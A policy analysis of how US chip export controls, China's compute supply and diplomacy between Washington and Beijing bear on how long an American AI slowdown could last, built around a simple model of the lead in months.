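The next table compares two invented cases, both starting from the 2.2 million above. With strict enforcement, rentals fall by three-quarters within a year, smuggling continues at half its 2025 rate of 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, and Washington licenses no more H200s. With weak enforcement, rentals do not change, smuggling continues at the 2025 rate, and ten Chinese companies buy all the H200s their licences allow in the first year.

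| | At the start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 2.2 million | 1.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Weak enforcement | 2.2 million | 3.4 million | 4.3 million |

Strict enforcement has its greatest effect in the first year, when rentals fall. After that, smuggled chips slowly replace the lost compute, and by the third year the total is almost back where it started. That total would be much smaller relative to the American supply if American companies kept buying chips at near their recent rate. Neither case accounts for chips that fail or for smugglers moving to more powerful ones.

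Weak enforcement nearly doubles the foreign supply in three years. The H200s account for a third of that increase and would all arrive in the first year, although Beijing has so far let in hardly any. Licensed sales are therefore the source that could change fastest in China's favour during a short slowdown.

Rhodium Group's scenarios, which include Chinese production, compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. If Washington enforces the controls strictly, the gap widens from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. If it instead makes a deal with Beijing on remote access, the gap peaks at 7:1 that year.

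By 2030, Chinese chip production makes more difference to the gap. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects a gap of 17 to one if that production grows slowly and five to one if it grows quickly. With a deal, the gap would be five to one with slow growth and three to one with fast growth. If a slowdown lasted until 2030, the chipmaking tools China has already bought could therefore matter more than all the chips it has smuggled.

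## How long a slowdown the chip gap would cover

Rhodium Group's ratios compare chip counts and don't directly measure how many months of slowdown the gap would cover. A country with a twelfth of the compute does not take twelve times as long to build an AI model, because it can copy others' work, pool its chips or find better methods. The simple model below converts the compute gap into time. It is an illustration with invented inputs, mainly useful for finding out which inputs matter most.

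### A model of the lead

The model has four inputs:

- **L** is the American lead, in months of progress at the pace before the slowdown.
- **s** is America's pace during the slowdown, as a fraction of its old pace. Full speed is 1 and a pause is 0.
- **a** is the pace China could manage from its own resources, which are its researchers, its data and all the chips it can use, however it got them.
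- **b** is how much China gains by following America, for example by copying its models or reading its papers. When America moves at s, following adds b × s to China's pace.

China's pace is therefore c = a + b × s. Each month it gains c − s months on America, so it catches up after L/(c − s) months. If s is at least a/(1 − b), America moves at least as fast as China, and China never catches up.

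Suppose L is 8 and a and b are both 0.4. If America halves its pace, China moves at 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6, of the old American pace. It gains a tenth of a month every month and needs 80 months to catch up. If America pauses, China has nothing new to follow and moves at 0.4, so it needs 20 months. If America slows to two-thirds of its old pace, China also moves at two-thirds, and the lead stays at eight months.

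Looser controls would give China more chips and so raise a. The table shows what happens if a rises to 0.6.

| American pace | China draws level if a = 0.4 | China draws level if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | Never | 40 months |
| Half | 80 months | about 27 months |
| Pause | 20 months | about 13 months |

The argument from a short lead depends on a = 1 and b = 0, in which case the extra time cannot exceed the lead. If a is 0.4 instead, an eight-month lead covers a 20-month pause, because China on its own advances much more slowly than America did before the pause.

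When America works at full speed, China's pace is the sum of a and b, which gives a rough check on the example. With both at 0.4, China moves at 0.8 and the American lead grows by 2.4 months a year. The lead shows little sign of growing that steadily. In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast a lead of three to six months, and current estimates run from about three to nine. If the lead is stable, a and b add up to 1. Keeping a at 0.4 then means raising b to 0.6, and the lead would cover 40 months at half pace instead of 80. It would still cover a pause of 20 months, because b has no effect when America stops.

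The figure for half pace depends on a small difference between two speeds, so a modest error in either speed can halve or double it. The figure for a pause depends only on L and a.

### Delayed following and faster research

The formula assumes that an American slowdown affects Chinese developers at once. In practice they would go on learning for a while from what American companies had already released. Suppose the delay is six months and a and b are both 0.4 again. China then keeps moving at 0.8 for the first six months, however slow America is. During an American pause, it closes 4.8 months of the gap in those six months and needs another eight months at 0.4 to close the remaining 3.2. It therefore draws level after 14 months, rather than the 20 the formula gives.

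Unreleased models could make the delay longer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports scores that Anthropic published on 4 December for models it uses only internally. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, while internal models from September and November score 181.8 and 186.3. If Anthropic stopped its research and released what it had, Chinese developers would still have better models to learn from for a while. Comparisons of released models probably also understate the lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back models too.

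A more serious weakness is that the formula keeps every pace constant, even though AI is now speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic" acceleration, at which progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company has already reached it.

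If the same thing happened in China while American companies held themselves to a fixed pace, the lead would run out much sooner. The last column of this table shows the result if a starts at 0.4 and doubles every year.

| American pace | Constant rates | Following delayed by six months | China's own pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | Never | Never, but the lead falls to 7.2 months | 21 months |
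| Half | 80 months | 68 months | 19 months |
| Pause | 20 months | 14 months | 13 months |

Acceleration shortens the gentler slowdowns most, because they rely on China staying slow for years, which it would not do. Under constant rates, the choice between half pace and two-thirds pace largely determines how long the slowdown can last, but with acceleration it changes the length by only two months.

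Before a slowdown, acceleration helps America. If American companies double their pace and Chinese companies stay at the same pace, China's own progress as a fraction of the American pace halves, so an a of 0.6 falls to 0.3. American developers would give up some of this advantage if they stopped using their newest models for research, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would require.

Chinese researchers can also use American models in their own work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models and found fast improvement in the skills that AI research needs. Chinese laboratories can therefore probably buy some of the acceleration that began in American ones, at least until the American companies close their accounts.

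A month of progress is also hard to define when the pace is changing. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before its later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, but capability test scores have not accelerated as much. An eight-month lead on one measure could be much longer or shorter on the other.

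### The size of the lead today

Recent estimates of L range from about three to nine months. Seth quotes Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, who said in July that six to nine months was "kind of an average" across models. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, also gives nine months as the upper end. At the lower end, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI matched an American closed model within 93 days, though its model still trails the best closed ones by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. The gap also varies by skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's earlier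 Kimi K3. The model scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The eight months in the example is near the top of the range of estimates. With four months, every time in the constant-rate table would be half as long.

### How fast China could move on its own

Chinese developers have complained that chips hold them back, which suggests a low a, but their clearest statements are old. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek spoke in 2024 and the Tencent executive in 2025. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a more recent account by an outsider, describes how Chinese laboratories have turned to engineering to make up for their shortage of chips.

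Chan gives several examples. Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek designed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another, that needs less computing power. The Chinese company Z.ai then adopted it. Moonshot built one of its Kimi models to store numbers in only four bits. Many of these methods reduce the computing power needed to run a model, which frees chips for research.

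Early reports overstated such savings. They put the cost of DeepSeek's R1 at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites later analysis that put it closer to $1.6 billion. The Project believes DeepSeek succeeded largely because it had bought many chips just before the controls took effect.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given the strongest evidence that methods can replace chips, at least within a single training run. In the post that accompanied the December figures, he wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger,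 in China, could complete a run of that size in five to ten weeks.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A Chinese company could have enough compute to repeat Anthropic's final training run but not necessarily the thousands of experiments that showed how to design it. It could skip many of those experiments if it learned the results from Anthropic. The progress it gained this way belongs to b and depends on Anthropic continuing to make progress.

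Anthropic's largest models may also have used more computation. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that the disclosure undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of training runs, replies that "most" models could exclude the biggest ones, Fable and Mythos. He guesses that the first Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods have cut this by a factor of three. If he is right, a rival would still need about 10^26 operations to match it and more to match Fable 5.2.

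#### From a compute gap to a time gap

How long a chip shortage delays a developer depends on how quickly methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If so, a developer can do next year with one chip what takes six today. A developer's effective compute is its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If its chips also grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, its effective compute grows 6 × 2.5 = 15-fold a year.

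If a developer always has a fifth of its rival's chips but uses equally good methods, it trails by as long as effective compute takes to grow fivefold. At fifteenfold growth a year, that is log 5 / log 15 of a year, or about seven months. With a seventh of the chips, the lag is about nine months. Both results fall inside Chhabra's range, but the match is partly luck, because national totals are only a rough guide to what individual companies use. If the number of chips used for training stays fixed and only methods improve, the lag from a fivefold gap is eleven months.

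By this calculation, doubling the compute gap adds only about three months to the lead. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to widen the gap from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027, which would lengthen the lead from about eight months to eleven. Tighter controls would therefore help more by holding down China's pace once the slowdown begins than by lengthening the lead at the start.

#### Putting a number on a

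The same method gives a rough value for a. It multiplies China's yearly growth in chips by the yearly gain from Chinese research alone and compares the result with fifteenfold growth. After one year, the foreign supplies counted earlier plus Chinese production would give China about 1.2 times as much compute with strict enforcement and about 1.7 times as much with weak enforcement.

The gain from Chinese research depends on researchers and on compute for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If China had as many researchers as America, equally good, but a fifth of the compute, it would improve its methods at 0.2^0.45, or 48%, of the American pace. Efficiency would then rise about 2.4-fold in a year, compared with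 sixfold at the American pace. With twice as many researchers as America, it would rise about 3.6-fold.

| Chinese researchers and enforcement | a | Pause covers | Half pace covers, with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as America, strict | 0.39 | 21 months | 89 months |
| As many as America, weak | 0.52 | 15 months | 36 months |
| Twice as many, strict | 0.54 | 15 months | 33 months |
| Twice as many, weak | 0.67 | 12 months | 22 months |

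The four values of *a* are close to the first example's range of 0.4 to 0.6. Stricter enforcement lowers *a* by 0.13 in both cases, less than the 0.2 assumed in that example. It would allow about six more months of pause if the two countries had equal research staff, and about three if China had twice as many researchers.

These results also cast doubt on the AI Futures Project's claim that a talent advantage barely matters. In the project's own extreme case, having a thousand times as many researchers makes progress 25 times as fast. If the relation is a simple power law, its exponent is about 0.47, so doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by nearly 40%, and quadrupling it would nearly double the pace. Gains of that size matter a great deal when the lead is eight months.

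Human talent may matter less as AI does more of the research, because the AI systems doing it need chips. A shortage of compute would then reduce research labour as well as experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a fifth of the compute now gives about half the pace, but it would give only a fifth of the pace if AI did all the work. Tadepalli's main finding also suggests a larger role for compute. METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli puts the share below 50% after accounting for the likely growth in research compute.

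Some methods also work less well on a small computing budget. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If the benefit grows evenly in between, a developer with a tenth of the larger budget would still get a threefold improvement. That is a fairly small handicap for China, since its best laboratories already train large models.

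If a is too low, the most likely reason is the assumption that a leading Chinese developer has only a fifth of its American rival's research compute. The CSIS paper by Barath Harithas argued that China could concentrate its chips in one laboratory. If that laboratory had as much research compute and as many staff as its American rival, a would be about 0.73 even under strict enforcement, and an eight-month lead would cover a pause of only eleven months.

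### How much China gains by following America

The forum post *["How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question]* asks how large the gap would be if America slowed down.

Those writers, tilmanr and Schaeffer, divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those derived from America. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. The split resembles a and b, except that smuggled chips belong in a, because they keep working at full speed when American laboratories slow down.

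They single out distillation because it probably matters a lot and because companies can do something about it. Chhabra said in July that America could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without it, which would mean distillation had halved the lead. He also said nearly all leading Chinese laboratories do it, and that Anthropic was shutting down accounts "on the order of millions" a week. Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation, so it has a reason to stress the damage. Nobody outside the companies can check the estimate.

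After a crackdown on distillation, an American slowdown would slow China less, but this drawback appears small in the model. If b fell from 0.4 to 0.2 and a stayed at 0.4, China would also move at half pace when America did, so it would never catch up. China would move more slowly than without the crackdown at every American pace except a complete pause, where b does not matter.

The crackdown would backfire only if Chinese developers replaced copying with their own research. If they replaced all the lost progress, a would rise to 0.6 and b would fall to 0.2. The chip gap would then cover 40 months at half pace instead of 80, or a pause of 13 months instead of 20. They would struggle to replace it all quickly, because original research needs more compute than copying.

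Chan doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress. He says it improves a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. As many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, have been Chinese. This evidence supports a higher value for a and a lower value for b than Chhabra's estimate does.

Open publication helps both countries. *America First* notes that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques now central to American models, so American companies would also have Chinese research to learn from during a slowdown. Chan adds that American companies have become less willing to share their best research. Chinese developers therefore probably learn less from American papers than they used to, and more from American models.

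The most direct attempt to separate these sources is a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, of how much each contributed to the capability of Kimi K3, made soon after Moonshot released the model. *America First* relies partly on this estimate to argue that a slower America would slow its rivals, but its author does not know how confident Leech would be in the figures. The figures also cover one model from one company, and the share of a model's capability that came from America is not quite the same as b, because Moonshot might have found another way to get some of the same results if it had had nothing to copy.

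### How far the proposed measures would slow America

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay hardly changes s. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is only slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Pretraining is also only one source of progress. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. A company that delays pretraining can keep improving the models it already has.

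Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI takes over AI research. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37. Researchers lose little because they keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

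A limit on research compute would slow America much more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move chips from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research, with auditors checking how the chips are used. In their example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (runaway progress from AI doing AI research) by a year.

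To convert these delays into values of s, suppose each milestone would otherwise be 12 months away. A delay of d months stretches the wait to 12 + d months, so the average pace is 12/(12 + d). The last two columns use a starting lead of eight months and b = 0.4.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Average s | Lead at the milestone if a = 0.4 | Lead at the milestone if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.99 | 10.4 months | 8.0 months |
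| 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.91 | 9.9 months | 7.3 months |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.74 | 8.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | about 12 months | 0.50 | 5.6 months | 0.8 months |

The conversion is rough because the forecasts concern different milestones and assume that research accelerates, but the differences between the measures are large. Anthropic's own measures would use up almost none of the lead, and a 60-day wait would leave most of it even if China's pace were 0.6. Of the measures in the table, only the cap could use up nearly all of it.

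The cap is also the only one that would give developers the extra year Amodei wants for safety work. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period is much shorter than that. So an eight-month lead could probably cover both the waiting period and everything Anthropic has done so far. A slowdown as long as Amodei wants would depend heavily on how fast China can move by itself.

The United States would also have to notice in time that its lead was running out. Harithas expected China to hide major advances, and thought the United States might not discover them for one or two years. That seems too pessimistic while leading Chinese developers release their models for anyone to test. A secret national project would be much harder to follow, and if the United States learned of its progress even six months late, it would have to end an eight-month slowdown soon after it began.

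## Whether Beijing would accept restraint while the controls stay

A slowdown can last longer than the American lead only if China slows down too. Critics of Amodei's plan say the chip controls rule that out. Nobody has tested this directly, because no American administration has offered Beijing a slowdown. But the two governments have held AI talks while the controls were in force, and China has responded to several new controls, so there is some evidence from official conduct.

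### The hotline agreed in September 2026

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. The White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Under the seventh point of the Chinese eight-point list, CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US reach eight points of consensus"), the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, plan the next session for November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The accounts match except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

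Beijing agreed to this about two weeks after its commerce ministry accused America of seeking a "computing power monopoly", and neither government announced any relief on chips in return. The controls do not rule out all cooperation on AI.

However, a hotline requires very little sacrifice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. A government that sends a warning risks some embarrassment and perhaps revealing a secret, whereas a Chinese developer that halved its pace for a year would lose six months of progress. The hotline is therefore good evidence that Beijing will talk about AI while the controls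 stay, but very weak evidence that it would slow down.

The United States and China have reached two agreements on human control of military decisions since the first broad chip rule, but neither limits how capable a country's AI may become. In November 2024, two years after the rule, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

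Beijing may value the talks partly because of the controls. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American officials treated the two governments' earlier AI dialogue as a specialised channel for managing security risks, while Chinese officials seemed to treat it more like the old climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship. A steadier relationship could mean fewer new controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)). If this is Beijing's motive, the threat of more controls gives it a reason to talk, which is the opposite of what the critics expect. That would not mean Beijing would slow its own AI in exchange for a calmer relationship.

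Chinese officials and scholars have said little about speed, but they have not ruled out limiting it. Two days after the visit, state radio broadcast comments by Diao Daming of Renmin University, who said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage the "pace and direction" of AI development (China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026)). His remark is not a policy, but state radio would be unlikely to broadcast an idea that Beijing found unacceptable.

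Washington is currently the more obvious obstacle. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As long as Trump is certain to refuse anything demanding, Xi can call for coordination without having to accept demanding limits himself.

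### What China did after new American restrictions

China's responses have ranged from a protest to restrictions that threatened American factories:

| Date | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | The next day, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| September 2025 | Export restrictions extended to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Ten days later, broad licence requirements for rare earths |
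| June 2026 | More Chinese companies on a Pentagon list of firms said to support China's military | Export bans on 10 American companies and procurement bans on 46 |
| October 2026 | An order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI | A protest |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | A protest and a threat of countermeasures |

The rare-earth restrictions got Washington to suspend the ownership rule for a year, in a truce that Trump and Xi reached in late 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed in return to remove its controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. So both governments have already traded export controls for concessions. But the concessions concerned minerals and trade, the main chip controls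 stayed, and neither side promised to limit its AI.

China's response in June 2026 was milder. Its targets included MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, but China chose them carefully. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) presents the response as a sign of continued competition in an otherwise stabilizing relationship. Hu Xinyue, an analyst quoted in China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026), thinks Beijing wanted to do some damage without upsetting relations with Washington. Xi's state visit went ahead three months later.

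The November rule is the best test, because BIS issued it three days before Trump and Xi were to meet. On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, but it also asked Washington to return to consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

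The next day Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which China Money Network describes as a break with nearly five decades of precedent. The two leaders met on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Their dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On 2 December Rhodium Group wrote that Washington still feared Chinese retaliation.

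Beijing's patience may not last. It was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit where the leaders met and had a trade truce to protect until 10 January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group thinks both presidents wanted to strengthen their personal ties before the new Congress took office. China had also suspended its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony only until late November, so it could easily retaliate later.

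Beijing has been quicker to break off talks because of Taiwan than because of chip controls. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, and nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. At the White House in September, Xi again linked strategic cooperation to American caution on Taiwan. On AI, he said the two countries should each develop their strengths "rather than guard against each other", but Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") reports no demand that Washington lift the chip controls first. Official accounts leave things out, so he may have raised chips in private.

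The record therefore gives little reason to think Beijing will refuse to talk while the controls stay. It does suggest that new controls set talks back. A deal to slow down could hold under the existing rules and then collapse if Washington added a new control.

### Why Beijing can read the same controls in different ways

Beijing has to guess whether Washington intends the controls as a security measure, an attempt to hold China down, or something to bargain with. Four features affect which reading seems most likely.

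BIS defends the controls on grounds of national security, and a country may reasonably refuse to sell a rival goods with military uses. Amodei wants to tighten them for a different reason, to widen the American lead. Chinese officials have less reason to believe the security argument when supporters of a slowdown openly call for using the controls for another purpose.

Timing also affects how Beijing would see the controls. Washington imposed the main ones almost four years before Amodei proposed a slowdown, so Beijing can treat them as existing conditions. A new rule announced together with a slowdown would look like part of the same plan. The timing of the November rule is ambiguous. Rhodium Group places it amid a domestic scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, and Garcia Herrero says officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the Trump administration. On that reading,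 Trump did not mean to insult his host. But the Treasury helped write the rule, and Bessent had given a speech promoting the AI dialogue only six days before the rule was released.

The third feature is scope. A ban on sales to military users is easier to defend as a security measure than one that covers every company with a Chinese parent, including those that rent chips in Malaysia. The foreign ministry objected to the November rule partly because it interfered in trade between China and other countries. In Shenzhen, Trump appeared to distinguish the most advanced chips from weaker ones, which he was willing to keep selling.

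China also has no clear way at present to get the controls lifted. The conditions on H200 sales don't let a Chinese company earn more chips by developing AI more carefully. If nothing China does can change a control, Beijing has good reason to see it as permanent. Washington could name conditions for lifting it, which would make it look more like a bargaining tool but would weaken Washington's claim that the goods are too dangerous to sell.

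In September the two governments agreed to build a relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Diao explains reciprocity as a balance of rights and obligations, in which neither side may keep all the rights while the other bears all the obligations. By that standard, it would be hard for Beijing to accept a shared slowdown while the export controls stayed unchanged.

Keeping trade and AI in separate diplomatic channels also makes such a bargain harder. CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026) ("What signals does the eight-point consensus send to the world?") explains that separate mechanisms should keep friction in one field from damaging the whole relationship. That helps the hotline stay open during a dispute over chips, but it also gives officials fewer chances to exchange chips for limits on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability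 in Beijing* describes a similar division in the new Board of Trade, which seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods" and to leave out advanced chips, AI and export controls. However, the first AI dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations, so at least some of the same officials deal with both subjects.

Beijing's view could also change as AI changes. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer thinks Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei probably reflects geopolitics and may not be permanent. It could soften if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Singer overstates the case a little in saying that Beijing "rejected" a slowdown, since its spokesperson never explicitly did. But the argument is plausible, and it does not depend on the controls, because a government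 that feared its own models would have a reason to slow down even on unequal terms.

### Arms control under the Western embargo

The Cold War offers the clearest example of rivals agreeing on limits during a technology embargo. From 1949 the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls were still in force when the superpowers limited their missiles in 1972, and when they agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of them. The 1987 treaty went ahead despite fury in Congress earlier that year over the news that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

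The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did the most damage to arms control. President Carter responded by asking the Senate to put off a second treaty on strategic weapons and by tightening technology exports. Although the Senate never approved the treaty, both countries largely kept to its limits for several more years. This shows that a limit on weapons can work while an embargo is in place.

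Conditions were easier than they would be for AI, however, partly because the Soviet Union could build its missiles without Western goods. Each country could also count the other's missile silos from space, whereas satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing. Singer describes the science of verifying an AI slowdown as "nascent".

The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers for land-based long-range missiles and the United States about 1,050. Washington accepted the lower limit partly because it was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. An AI agreement might also need to compensate the side with weaker technology, and China would very likely ask for that compensation in chips.

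A sale from the same year serves as a warning. The United States let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision grinding machines for making tiny ball bearings. Critics later argued that the machines had helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. How much they helped is disputed, but Washington could not get them back.

### Four ways to combine controls with an offer

#### Keep the controls fixed and offer talks

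Washington could keep the current controls, slow down, and invite China to slow down too. Beijing would gain whatever safety a slower America provides, but no more access to chips. It might also value a promise of no new controls, which Garcia Herrero thinks it needs most.

The risk to Washington would be fairly small if China promised to slow down but secretly carried on. The earlier model assumes an eight-month American lead and sets China's own pace at 0.39. In six months of cheating, China would gain about half a month on America if America ran at half speed, and more than two months if America had paused completely. Because the controls would have stayed in place, Washington would have no relief to withdraw, and BIS could end a freeze on new controls at once.

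But if the rules don't change, more chips get past them over time. Before BIS closed the gap, China bought about 237,000 Nvidia chips designed to fall just under the first rule's limits. Washington could reserve the right to close loopholes, but Beijing would probably not accept that closing a loophole is different from adding a new control. Supporters of the November rule said it closed a loophole, while China's commerce ministry called it a departure from the leaders' consensus.

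#### Tighten the controls during the slowdown

Amodei prefers this option. It protects America best if China never intended to cooperate, because under strict enforcement an eight-month lead would cover a pause of about 21 months, compared with 15 under weak enforcement. Beijing would gain only the safety benefit and would lose compute while its rival asked it to hold back.

Washington would be betting that China's response stayed mild. Beijing could restrict minerals and rare earths again, or leave the AI dialogue, which would make a matching slowdown less likely.

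Goldstein and Salib's plan relies on the threat of tighter controls. Threatening them might serve Washington better than imposing them, because the effects may be hard to undo. Washington can repeal a rule in a day, but data-centre owners in Southeast Asia may have sold their chips before it does.

#### Trade relief for verified Chinese limits

The third option, under which China would accept limits on its frontier AI in return for compute, comes closest to answering the Chinese complaint. The form of the compute matters a great deal, because Washington can cut off some kinds and not others. The table uses the earlier estimates for rentals, H200 licences and Huawei's Ascend chips.

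| Relief | What China could gain | What Washington could take back |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips abroad | About 770,000 H100-equivalents, the rentals that strict enforcement would end | Almost all of it, within days or months |
| H200s | About 750,000 H100-equivalents, if ten companies bought all they were allowed | Only chips not yet shipped |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 500,000 H100-equivalents from 4 million stacks | Only memory not yet shipped |
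| Chipmaking tools | About 150,000 H100-equivalents a year for every 1,000 wafers a month | Only maintenance and spare parts |

Rentals and H200s would add almost the same amount of compute. Either would raise China's own pace in the model from about 0.39 to 0.46. During a half-speed slowdown, America would then lose about one month of its lead to six months of undetected cheating, instead of half a month. If the deal failed, Washington could end China's access to rented chips and bring its pace back down. But China would keep any H200s it had bought, and an eight-month American lead would then cover a pause of between 17 and 18 months instead of 21.

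Washington could limit the damage by delivering the chips in instalments. At 62,500 H200s a month, delivering all 750,000 would take a year. If China cheated from the start and American inspectors took six months to notice, China would keep 375,000. Halving either the size of the monthly instalments or the time inspectors took to detect cheating would halve the loss.

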